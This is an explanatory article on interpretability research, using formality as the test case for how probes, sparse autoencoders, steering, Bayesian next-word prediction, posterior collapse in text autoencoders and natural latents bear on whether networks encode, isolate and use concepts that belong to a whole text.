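# Do neural networks learn human concepts, and why do they or their interpreters miss global ones?

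## What it means for a network to have a human concept

A neural network converts its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Training determines what each number stands for, so people who study the network have to work it out afterwards. Part of this work, known as interpretability research, is to check whether the internal numbers correspond to categories that people use, such as "dog", "past tense" or "polite". Researchers easily find units in language models that respond to one particular word, and units in image models that respond to stripes. They less often find categories that belong to a whole text or a whole picture, and they disagree about whether the networks lack these categories or the tools fail to detect them.

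Formality is a convenient test case, because a writer can change it and leave the content nearly untouched. Take two notices:

> The library will close at noon on Friday owing to essential repairs. We apologise for any inconvenience.

> heads up, library's shutting at 12 on friday, they've gotta fix some stuff. sorry!!

Researchers have collected large sets of sentence pairs that differ in formality. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) sampled 53,000 informal sentences from each of two topic areas on Yahoo Answers and asked crowdworkers to rewrite each one formally.

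Suppose a language model processes both notices. We might say it has the concept of formality if formal and informal texts produce activations different enough for someone to tell them apart. We might also require an identifiable component that responds to formal texts and not to others. A sceptic could accept that the model meets both conditions and still ask whether its behaviour would change if this internal difference were removed.

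### Representations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called a representation. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) examines two small models, Pythia-160m, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304. Image models also compute representations, for patches of an image or for the whole image.

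Some other fields use the word "representation" more strictly. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys its meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information is a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses also require the information to be in a format that the rest of the system could use, or to actually affect behaviour. Machine learning researchers mostly use the loose sense, so they have to test the stricter requirements separately.

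Each number in the vector is the activation of one neuron, and most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as any one input has only a few of the properties. On that account, researchers should look for concepts as directions in the space of representations. A feature is a direction or learned unit whose activation researchers read as a sign that something is present.

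Researchers can build a direction for a concept by hand. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) builds one for formality from five pairs of words, such as test/verify and winner/recipient, in which the second word is more formal. This requires knowing which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand.

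An autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code and to reconstruct the input from the code. In the classic version the code is much shorter than the input, which forces compression. An SAE has a code that is usually longer than the input, but only a few of its entries may differ from zero at once. Write $x$ for a representation taken from the network under study, $a$ for the code, whose entries are the feature activations, and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder are

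$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where the $W$ terms are learned matrices, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$; a larger $\lambda$ drives more activations to zero. A popular alternative, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In both, each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the SAE rebuilds every representation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

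The loss doesn't refer to human concepts. People name a feature later, by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on a layer of only 512 neurons and found many features with short, sensible descriptions. They took no position on whether a network is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

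Most SAEs for language are token-level, meaning that they reconstruct each token's representation separately, and the loss has no term that links one token to the next. This may do little harm for a concept like "Korean text". It is more of a problem for formality, because no single token in the library's notice makes the notice formal.

### Local concepts, and three meanings of "global"

The presence of a local concept depends only on a single token, a short phrase or a small image region. One example is whether a text contains the word "gotta". A global concept, such as formality, topic or overall shape, is a property of the whole text or image. The two are easy to confuse because global concepts come with surface cues, which are words, phrases or punctuation marks that tend to accompany a concept but don't constitute it. "Gotta" is a surface cue for informality, but a formal linguistics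 article can discuss the word.

Bhalla and colleagues build this distinction into a simple model of how people write. In the model, the next token depends on the text so far and on two kinds of hidden variable. "High-level or global" variables stay roughly constant through a passage, while "low-level or local" ones change from token to token. In a sentence explaining photosynthesis, "discussion of plant biology" should apply throughout, while "plural noun" applies only at words like "plants".

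The literature also uses "global" in two different senses. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) applies it to relations between broad categories high in a hierarchy, such as dogs and fish, and applies "local" to relations between closely related ones, such as breeds of dog. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares whole networks and uses "global" for large-scale geometry. Its global measures compare the arrangement of all points in two representation spaces, while its local measures check only whether the same items are near neighbours in both. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this second usage mixes the scale of a comparison with its content, since a comparison at any scale can test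 either which items are linked or how far apart they lie.

These meanings vary independently. "Animal" is a general category, but it is local in a photograph where a small dog in the corner is enough for it to apply. The outline of a dalmatian is global but highly specific. Two networks could both register formality and still differ considerably in how far apart they place texts. From here on, "global" on its own means belonging to a whole text or image.

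### Encoded: what a probe can recover

In the weakest useful sense, a network has a concept if it encodes it, meaning that a trained readout can recover the concept from the network's representations. The usual readout is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a human label from a representation. For example, a researcher might collect texts that people have labeled formal or informal, run them through the network, train the probe on some of the resulting vectors and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector with a threshold.

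The restriction to simple readouts matters because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a sufficiently complicated decoder could recover an object's identity from the signals of the retina, and few people would say that the retina therefore has the concept of a chair. Whether a concept counts as "encoded" always depends on which class of readouts is allowed. A failed linear probe shows only that the concept is not available in linear form.

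A successful probe may not show that the network has a concept, because a probe with enough parameters can learn a labelling that has little to do with what the network computes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, which gives every word type a random label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Accuracy can still understate the difference between the two tasks. Voita and Titov found a layer where the probe reached 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. When they measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, the real labels needed 85 kilobits and the random ones 470.

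A probe may also recover the wrong property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seemed to identify which of three kinds of reasoning a question called for. The questions came from three datasets with different layouts, so the researchers trained an identical probe to predict the dataset, then repeated the test after removing whatever a linear model could predict from the format. Similarly, if every formal text in a collection is a legal letter and every informal one is a chat message, a probe for formality can score well by detecting only the topic.

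### Isolated: how well one feature matches the labels

A tool isolates a concept when one feature, or a small named set of features, matches it. The standard way to measure the match is to treat the feature as a crude classifier. If the concept is formality, a text is classified as formal when the feature's activation is above zero (the feature "fires"). Suppose people have labelled 1,000 texts and found 100 formal, and a feature fires on 80 texts, of which 60 are formal.

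| | Formal | Not formal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 20 |
| Feature is silent | 40 | 880 |

Precision is the share of firings that are right, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of formal texts on which the feature fires, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{1.35} \approx 0.67,$$

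and so it is high only when both are.

Whether 0.67 is a good score depends on how common the concept is. In this example, a useless feature that fires on every text would score about 0.18. If half of the texts were formal, it would also score 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little without a baseline. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE with random weights gets under the same matching procedure.

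*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) gives a real example of a concept close to formality. It looked for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google, using words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick", so that the word alone would not show whether its use was slang. One feature had a precision of 0.966 but a recall of only 0.240, for an F1 of 0.384. About 41% of the tokens in the test were slang, so a rule that called every token slang would have had an F1 of about 0.58. Other features fired on more than 85% of the slang tokens, but with much lower precision. Kialy and colleagues conclude that many partly overlapping features share the signal, rather than a single "slang neuron" carrying it.

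This is why the definition allows for a small set of features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" in bird photographs, which an SAE may split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Their procedure adds features one at a time, up to three in their main tests, and counts the concept as present if any of them fires. Three-feature sets consistently beat single features, but both fell well short of a linear probe trained on the original representations, so the network encoded bird attributes that its SAEs did not isolate.

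The set of features must be limited in size, because a classifier that can weigh all of an SAE's features freely is just another probe. Its success would show that the network encodes the concept, which is a weaker result.

### Concepts as sets and concepts as rules

An F1 score compares the set of texts that people call formal with the set on which the feature fires. It therefore treats a concept as its extension, the collection of things it applies to. Philosophers have long debated whether a concept is its extension or an abstract rule that exists apart from any examples and determines which things belong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, argue that interpretability researchers mostly treat concepts as extensions, whatever they may believe, because they find a feature's meaning by looking at the examples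 that activate it and check that meaning against further examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a characteristic that one can describe in words, but the test they describe still compares sets of texts, since a language model labels texts by the description and researchers compare those labels with the feature's activations.

Treating a concept as a set of examples lets people agree about it without agreeing on a definition. Few readers could state a rule for formality, but readers can still grade texts by it, for instance on a scale from −3 to 3. However, different rules can pick out the same examples. In a collection where the formal texts are exactly the ones without contractions, no score computed on that collection can separate "formal" from "free of contractions".

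Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in Gemma-2-2B. They tested whether features for the first letter of a word match the letters, a concept with an undisputed rule. Only about 5% of the cases they checked were close matches. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a neighbouring concept, something like "a b near the start of a word or word-part". A written rule for that feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the entire vocabulary, so the held-out sample made an approximate match look like a close one.

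Human labels provide a standard of error, which a feature alone cannot. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, requires that a network's activations be capable of misrepresenting a property before they count as representing it. For example, a feature that fires on a joke email in mock legal prose is right if it is treated as a detector of legal vocabulary, but arguably wrong if it is treated as a detector of formality. Determining which description fits requires human labels and a collection varied enough to include such emails.

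### Used: what happens when someone intervenes

A network uses a concept when its encoding of that concept helps cause its output. To show this, a researcher has to change something inside the network and observe the effect on the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) illustrates this with a toy network whose true features are known. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover that network's true feature directions with a precision of 1.00, but the finding is only correlational until someone switches a feature off and checks that the matching output changes and little else does.

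*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a probe recovered a property with high accuracy although the network's task did not require it. Similarly, a network that sorts messages by topic might encode their formality without ever using it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that a network cannot use a property that nobody could extract from its representations, so encoding a property is necessary for using it, but not sufficient.

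There is positive evidence for informal register. Kialy and colleagues took ten features that ranked high for slang in English, Hebrew and Russian alike, averaged their directions, and added the result to the model's activations at every token it generated, a technique called steering. They varied the strength and direction of the steering. In six languages not used to choose the features, the average formality of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.548 at the formal end to 0.245 at the informal end. Steering with random features did not produce the same shift. A language model scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62).

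Steering shows that pushing a representation along a direction changes the network's output. It doesn't show how much the network depends on that direction without steering, so researchers test this by removing the property and measuring how the network's performance changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a 2021 experiment that did this by repeatedly projecting the property out of the representation. How accurately a probe had recovered a property did not correlate with how much the task suffered without it.

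A feature's activating examples also don't reliably predict its effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes moved the output against the intended direction. A claim that a model uses a concept also needs to specify what the model uses it for. A model might draw on formality to set the tone of a reply and ignore it when counting words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes every claim less general. But experimenters will find task-relativity hard to avoid, since they always have to pick some task.

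The three strengths do not always occur together, as formality shows. A network may encode formality as the sum of a hundred small contributions, such as contractions, greetings and sentence length, so that a probe detects it but no single feature matches the probe. An SAE may isolate formality in one feature with an F1 of 0.9, yet the model's replies may stay just as formal when that feature is set to zero, perhaps because other features duplicate the information. A network may also use formality even though no SAE feature isolates it. Isolation depends on the tool as well as the network, so it is not a prerequisite for use.

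### Two ways to miss a global concept

When a search for a formality feature finds nothing, the network may lack the concept or the tool may have missed it. Bhalla and colleagues consider both explanations for why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) applied to language models often find features like "The" at the start of a sentence. They find it more plausible that the SAE misses deeper structure because it treats tokens as unrelated to one another. The alternative is that language models are sophisticated next-token predictors without such structure.

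Networks and their interpreters probably both miss global concepts. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well 40 models capture writing style, finds that nearly all models built specifically for style outperform the best general-purpose model trained to match texts by meaning. For such general-purpose models, at least part of the problem lies in the network, because training to match meaning tends to shrink differences in formality. Two notices about the same library closure should end up close together even if one is formal and the other is casual.

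A natural first test is to train a probe for formality on the network's original representations. If the probe succeeds, even on texts where topic and surface cues don't predict formality, the network encodes the concept, and an SAE with no feature for it has missed it. An SAE can lose information but cannot add any, since it computes its features from the representation alone. Peng and colleagues offer this as a reason why Kantamneni and colleagues found, across 113 text classification tasks, that classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained directly on the language model's representations. If the probe fails, the network may lack the concept, encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or encode it at a different layer or token from the one the researcher chose.

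## Theory: when training makes a network encode a property of a whole text

Whether a network encodes formality depends partly on what its training rewards. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and a short argument from probability theory suggests that this rewards tracking formality. But text autoencoders can have a code set aside for properties of the whole text and still learn to leave it unused. Researchers have also attempted a more ambitious theory of which properties any good model of the world will pick up, whatever its design.

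### Predicting the next word when the register is hidden

Suppose every writer picks a register, formal or informal, before starting a text and keeps to it throughout. Half of all texts are formal, and no text states its register. At certain points the writer chooses between two wordings with the same meaning, such as "cannot" and "can't", "children" and "kids", or "I apologise" and "I'm sorry". Writers choose the formal wording 80% of the time in formal texts and 20% of the time in informal ones.

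By Bayes' rule, each formal wording multiplies the odds that the text is formal by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each informal wording divides them by 4. For a text with "cannot", "children" and "apologise" in that order, the odds develop like this:

| Cue words so far | Odds, formal to informal | Probability that the text is formal | Probability that the next wording is formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
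| "cannot" | 4:1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| "cannot", "children" | 16:1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| "cannot", "children", "apologise" | 64:1 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

If the third word had been "sorry", the odds would have dropped back to 4:1. The last column is 0.8 times the probability that the text is formal plus 0.2 times the probability that it is informal. It changes whenever the probability that the text is formal changes, so a predictor that gets the last column right must have computed this revised probability, which statisticians call the posterior, or something equivalent.

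A language model's loss on each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave that word. The loss is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. A predictor that ignores register gives every wording a probability of 0.5, so its loss over three cue words is 2.08 nats. A predictor that tracks register has a loss of 1.35 nats on the text above and 2.53 on a text with mixed wordings, for an average of 1.91. Tracking register therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.17 nats over three cue words. Over a hundred cue words, it lowers the loss by about 18.6 nats, because the predictor soon puts nearly all its probability on one register, which lowers its expected loss at every later choice.

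Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory of language models on this idea. In their setting every document has a hidden "concept", which is a statistical pattern that governs how the document unfolds and need not be anything people have a word for. The best prediction averages over the possible concepts, weighting each by its posterior:

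$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

They wanted to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proved that as the examples accumulate, the model's top answer becomes the one the right concept would give. The proof requires each example to favour the right concept by more than the error from stringing unrelated examples together.

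To test this, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose as they put more examples in the prompt. When they drew all the training documents from a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. The networks also failed on prompts generated from five concepts absent from training. If this carries over to real text, a network learns to infer a hidden property only when that property varies in its training data.

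The theory describes a perfect predictor, but real networks with similar losses can differ in how well they infer the concept. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer (the design behind current language models) had a loss of 1.33, and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) had a loss of 1.35. The transformer answered only 85% of the prompts correctly, while the LSTM answered 96% correctly.

These tests concern the networks' answers. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, looked at the representations. They begin from the notion of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary $s$ of the text so far that predicts the next token as well as the full text does:

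$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

In the register example, the posterior is such a summary, at least for predicting cue words. Zhang, Li and Griffiths argue that a network that predicts perfectly should represent a summary of this kind, and they used linear probes to look for one in three-layer transformers. In the experiment closest to hidden registers, each training sequence was a list of random points from inside one of 784 possible rectangles. The rectangle, like a register, was a property of the whole sequence and was never stated in it. With equally spaced grid lines, the probe identified the rectangle with 87.3% accuracy after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With unequal spacing, which makes some rectangles hard to tell apart, accuracy was 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50.

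The transformers also appear to discard information they no longer need. In a test with sequences of random numbers, a probe could recover the tenth number perfectly from the representation at that position, but its estimates of the previous nine were noisy. The representation did encode their average well. In another test, the hidden state changed from token to token. A probe recovered the network's forecast of the next state with 90.8% accuracy, but one token later, when that forecast was out of date, accuracy fell to 66.6% and varied widely between training runs.

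All of this data came from simple generators with a known list of hidden states, and nobody has such a list for English prose. A network could also track the posterior without having anything we would call a concept of formality. In the two-register example, it only needs to keep a running tally of surface cues, adding 1.39 to the log odds for each formal wording and subtracting 1.39 for each informal one. But going somewhat beyond this tally improves prediction. When a formal article quotes the word "gotta", formal wording usually follows, so a network that counts the quotation as evidence of informality will predict the next few sentences less accurately.

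A transformer can also attend to all the earlier tokens at every position, so it might estimate the register only where the next word depends on it. A probe applied to other tokens could then fail even though the model tracks register well.

### Posterior collapse in text autoencoders

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, wanted a language model with an explicit vector for the whole sentence, which would capture style and topic. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a text $x$ into a probability distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, where an ordinary autoencoder would produce a single code. The decoder receives a code $z$ drawn from this distribution and predicts the text word by word. Training minimises

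$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[-\ln p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes for this text lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. It penalizes information in the code, because its average over texts is at least the number of nats that the code carries about the text. If this average is zero, every text gets the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information about the text for the decoder to use.

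In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' first runs, the KL term went to zero, which researchers call posterior collapse. The decoder was a language model that read the earlier words of the sentence, and it did about as well without the code.

The two-register example shows why. If the code carries as much information about the register as the three cue words do, which is 0.41 nats on average, a decoder that receives the code has a loss of 1.50 nats on the words.

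| Decoder | Average loss without a code | Average loss with a register code |
|---|---|---|
| reads the earlier words | 1.91 | 1.50 + 0.41 = 1.91 |
| does not read them | 2.08 | 1.50 + 0.41 = 1.91 |

A decoder that reads the earlier words works out the register for itself, so the code costs exactly as much as it saves. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, explain why the tie goes against the code in practice. The VAE's average loss can be no lower than

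$$\mathcal{H}(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\text{data})$ is the lowest loss any model could reach and the other term is the encoder's error, the gap between its distribution over codes and the correct one. A decoder that ignores the code avoids this error altogether. For example, an encoder that always named the likelier register, with no allowance for doubt, would raise the total from 1.91 to 2.03 nats.

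Bowman and colleagues had put much of the blame on optimisation, arguing that early in training the decoder learns more easily from previous words than from a noisy code, and that it never learns to use the code later. Chen and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that a sufficiently powerful decoder would ignore the code even if optimisation were perfect. Better training schedules would fix only the optimisation problem.

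A binary register contains at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, so knowing it cannot reduce the total loss of a decoder that already makes full use of the earlier words by more than that, however long the text is. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of the same form: with $N$ possible sources and a context of length $\tau$, the in-context error is at most $\log(N)/\tau$. Bowman and colleagues' ordinary language model had a loss of about 100 nats on an average sentence of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, so its loss on a few paragraphs would be many hundreds of nats. A small improvement in guessing common words would therefore reduce the loss by more than a perfect register code could.

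This is consistent with the 18.6 nats that tracking register saves over a hundred cue words, because that figure compares a predictor that uses its earlier words with one that doesn't. If a decoder already uses them, a separate code can supply only the 0.69 nats.

Most remedies weaken the decoder or reduce the penalty for using the code. Bowman and colleagues hid some of the previous words from the decoder during training and gradually raised the weight on the KL term, which is this penalty, from zero to one. Their VAE then had a loss of 101 nats per sentence, including 2 from the KL term, which was slightly worse than the ordinary language model. When they hid all the previous words, the VAE's loss was 125 nats, including 15 from the KL term, compared with 135 for a model that had neither the previous words nor a code. But that VAE's decoder could no longer write grammatical sentences.

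Chen and colleagues used the same effect to choose what goes into the code. Their image decoder received only a small window of neighbouring pixels, so it could handle texture by itself, but the overall shape of an object had to come through the code. They point out that a decoder that received only a blurred version of the whole image would force the code to carry fine texture instead. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) proposes leaving the decoder unrestricted and requiring the code to also reconstruct an auxiliary target. The code then has to carry information anyway, and the decoder does better by using it.

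A code that the decoder uses does not necessarily hold style or topic. Bowman and colleagues found that their codes held mostly syntactic information, such as the number of words and their parts of speech, along with some topic. Sentences with similar syntax but opposite sentiment could have similar codes. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, disputed that such codes are global at all. They split the reconstruction loss by word position to see which words the code helped reconstruct, and found that VAEs tended to memorise the first words and the sentence length. This fits the theory rather well, since a decoder has few or no earlier words from which to predict the first ones. Variants that ignored word order or started from a pretrained language model produced codes from which topic and sentiment were easier to predict.

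Later methods have reduced collapse but not eliminated it. *Generative Text Modeling through Short Run Inference* (2021) replaces the encoder with a short search for a code that suits each text, and reports no sign of collapse and better classification from the codes. But *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a language autoencoder in which some dimensions of the code still collapsed to the prior until its designers took countermeasures. The loss curve may not reveal collapse. In an experiment from *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026), reconstruction loss fell under every penalty setting, but under a strong KL penalty, giving the decoder another sentence's code barely changed the words it predicted. The swap had a larger effect with "free bits", a rule that lets the code carry some information without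 penalty.

At the other extreme, *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder, built from a pretrained language model, whose code determines nearly every word of the text. Image captions decoded from the same code with different random choices differed by 0.016 on average, on a measure where 0 means identical. Captions decoded from different codes for the same image differed by 0.829. Such a code surely encodes formality, but it also encodes everything else, so we learn little from it about whether formality is encoded separately.

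After posterior collapse, a VAE can still encode the property in its decoder, which infers register from the earlier words and must carry the result in its activations. A probe for formality could therefore succeed on the decoder's activations even if it fails on the code.

### Natural latents

So far the answer has depended on the training objective and the decoder. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world also limits which concepts a good learner will form. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth summarises it as three claims: the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts usually fits in a short summary, most human concepts are such summaries, and a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones.

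Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into mathematics. Divide a system into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and let $\Lambda$ be some hidden variable. They call $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the parts to be independent of one another once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda).$$

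The second, redundancy, requires each part to be enough to determine $\Lambda$ almost exactly, so that the remaining uncertainty is below some small $\epsilon$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no further information about those in a distant chunk.

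Their main theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about the parts but may explain them with different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. If one agent's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever variable the other agent uses. This is because the other agent's variable must capture everything the parts have in common, which includes $\Lambda$ by redundancy. The converse also holds. If $\Lambda$ is a function of every variable the other agent could use, then each part alone must determine $\Lambda$, because a single part is one of those variables.

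The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it 1,000 times more. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. It follows that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

Whether formality meets the redundancy condition depends on the size of the parts. In the two-register example, seeing a single cue word only reduces the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, so formality fails badly when the parts are words. Wentworth and Lorell recommend larger parts for this reason. If we cut a text in half and each half has twenty cue words, either half alone leaves less than 0.01 nats. A local concept, such as whether the text contains "gotta", fails however we cut the text, because we can't tell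 from a half without the word whether the other half has it. Redundancy therefore matches the distinction between global and local concepts quite closely. Real texts are less tidy, since a cover letter can end with a casual postscript, and a two-line notice may be too short to divide.

Formality clearly doesn't satisfy the mediation condition, because knowing that a text is formal doesn't make its two halves independent. The two halves of a notice about a library closure, for example, also share a subject, a language and an author. At best, formality is one component of a larger variable that includes these as well.

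But formality may not need to meet both conditions, because the core of the proof requires redundancy from one variable and mediation from the other. If a text's formality is clear from either half alone, then any variable that accounts for everything the halves share must also determine formality. A network that fully captured how the first half bears on the second would therefore have to encode formality, though possibly thoroughly mixed with topic.

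The theorem uses a weak sense of "determine". A verbatim copy of half the text also satisfies mediation, but it determines the register only in the sense that some function, however complicated, could compute the register from it. A linear probe allows only a linear function. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which would rule out storing the text verbatim, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. They also note that many systems have no natural latent, even approximately.

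The broader hypothesis has also drawn objections. A reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, in which Wentworth introduced the research project, points out that languages, cultures and even academic fields arrive at different abstractions although human brains are much alike. For example, French speakers mark formality by choosing between "tu" and "vous", while English speakers express a similar distinction through vocabulary, contractions and greetings, and it is not obvious that both groups are tracking the same variable. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that if two otherwise identical systems have different cameras, one colour and one black-and-white, they will not both form a concept of blue. Similarly, a language model trained on text stripped of capital letters and punctuation could not learn the part of formality that they carry.

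Wentworth and Lorell cite measured similarities between networks as evidence that concepts converge, but their theorem doesn't depend on those measurements. For formality, the theorem implies that the better a network captures what distant parts of a text have in common, the less information about register it can be missing.

### When to expect a network to encode formality

These arguments imply that training pushes a network towards encoding a property of whole texts when the property varies in the training data, information about it helps lower the loss, and the network has no easier way to get that information. The controlled probing tests from 2020 showed that a network can also encode a property without this pressure, so an unmet condition is a reason to doubt that the network encodes the property, but not proof that it doesn't.

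Formality easily meets the variation condition, at least in a model trained on web pages, which include both legal notices and forum posts. A model trained only on court judgments would have no register to infer because its training data would contain only one, as with Xie and colleagues' single-concept networks.

Whether encoding a text's formality lowers the loss depends on the training task. It helps a model predict the next word, since formality affects the choice between "children" and "kids". But it makes it harder to match texts by meaning, which is what models like the general-purpose ones in the STEB benchmark learn to do.

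The condition about easier routes is the hardest to check. In a text VAE, the easier route is the decoder's access to earlier words. An ordinary language model has one too, because recent words carry much of the information. In the two-register example, a predictor with no information about the register has a loss of 0.69 nats per cue word, and one that is given the register has a loss of 0.50. A predictor that uses only the last three cue words has a loss of 0.57, which is about two thirds of the possible reduction. Training therefore favours an estimate for the whole text much less strongly than an estimate for the last few sentences. The two estimates would nearly always agree on a text that keeps to one register, so a probe would have to use texts in which they differ, such as a formal report that has just quoted a long chat message.

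## Theory: why sparsity can drop a global concept that the network encodes

Suppose a language model encodes formality clearly enough for a linear probe to detect it at every token. A token-level SAE trained on the same representations may still have no feature that matches it. The training objective favors accurate reconstruction with few active features, and omitting formality or spreading it across other features can produce a lower loss than giving it a feature of its own.

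### Competition for the active features

Let a token's representation in a formal text be the sum of three parts along orthogonal directions: 1.0 of word identity, 0.6 of syntax and 0.3 of formality. In an informal text the formality part is zero. A probe that measures representations along the formality direction gets 0.3 for every token of a formal text and 0 for every token of an informal one. It classifies them perfectly even though the formality part is small, because nothing else varies along that direction.

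Suppose we train a top-2 SAE that has a feature for each word, each syntactic role and formality. Leaving a part out adds the square of its size to the reconstruction error: 1.00 for word identity, 0.36 for syntax and 0.09 for formality. The best code therefore keeps word identity and syntax and drops formality at every token. The reconstruction still looks good because it preserves 94% of the representation's squared length.

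An L1 penalty has a similar effect. When the directions are orthogonal, it lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the activation is smaller than $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the activation for word identity falls to 0.7, syntax to 0.3, and formality to zero.

Formality is at a further disadvantage because it is global. Over a text of 100 tokens, dropping formality adds 9 to the total error, while dropping the identity of a single word adds 1. An SAE that wrote one code for the whole text would therefore keep formality before the identity of any single word. A token-level SAE has to encode formality again at every token, and at every token two other parts reduce the error more.

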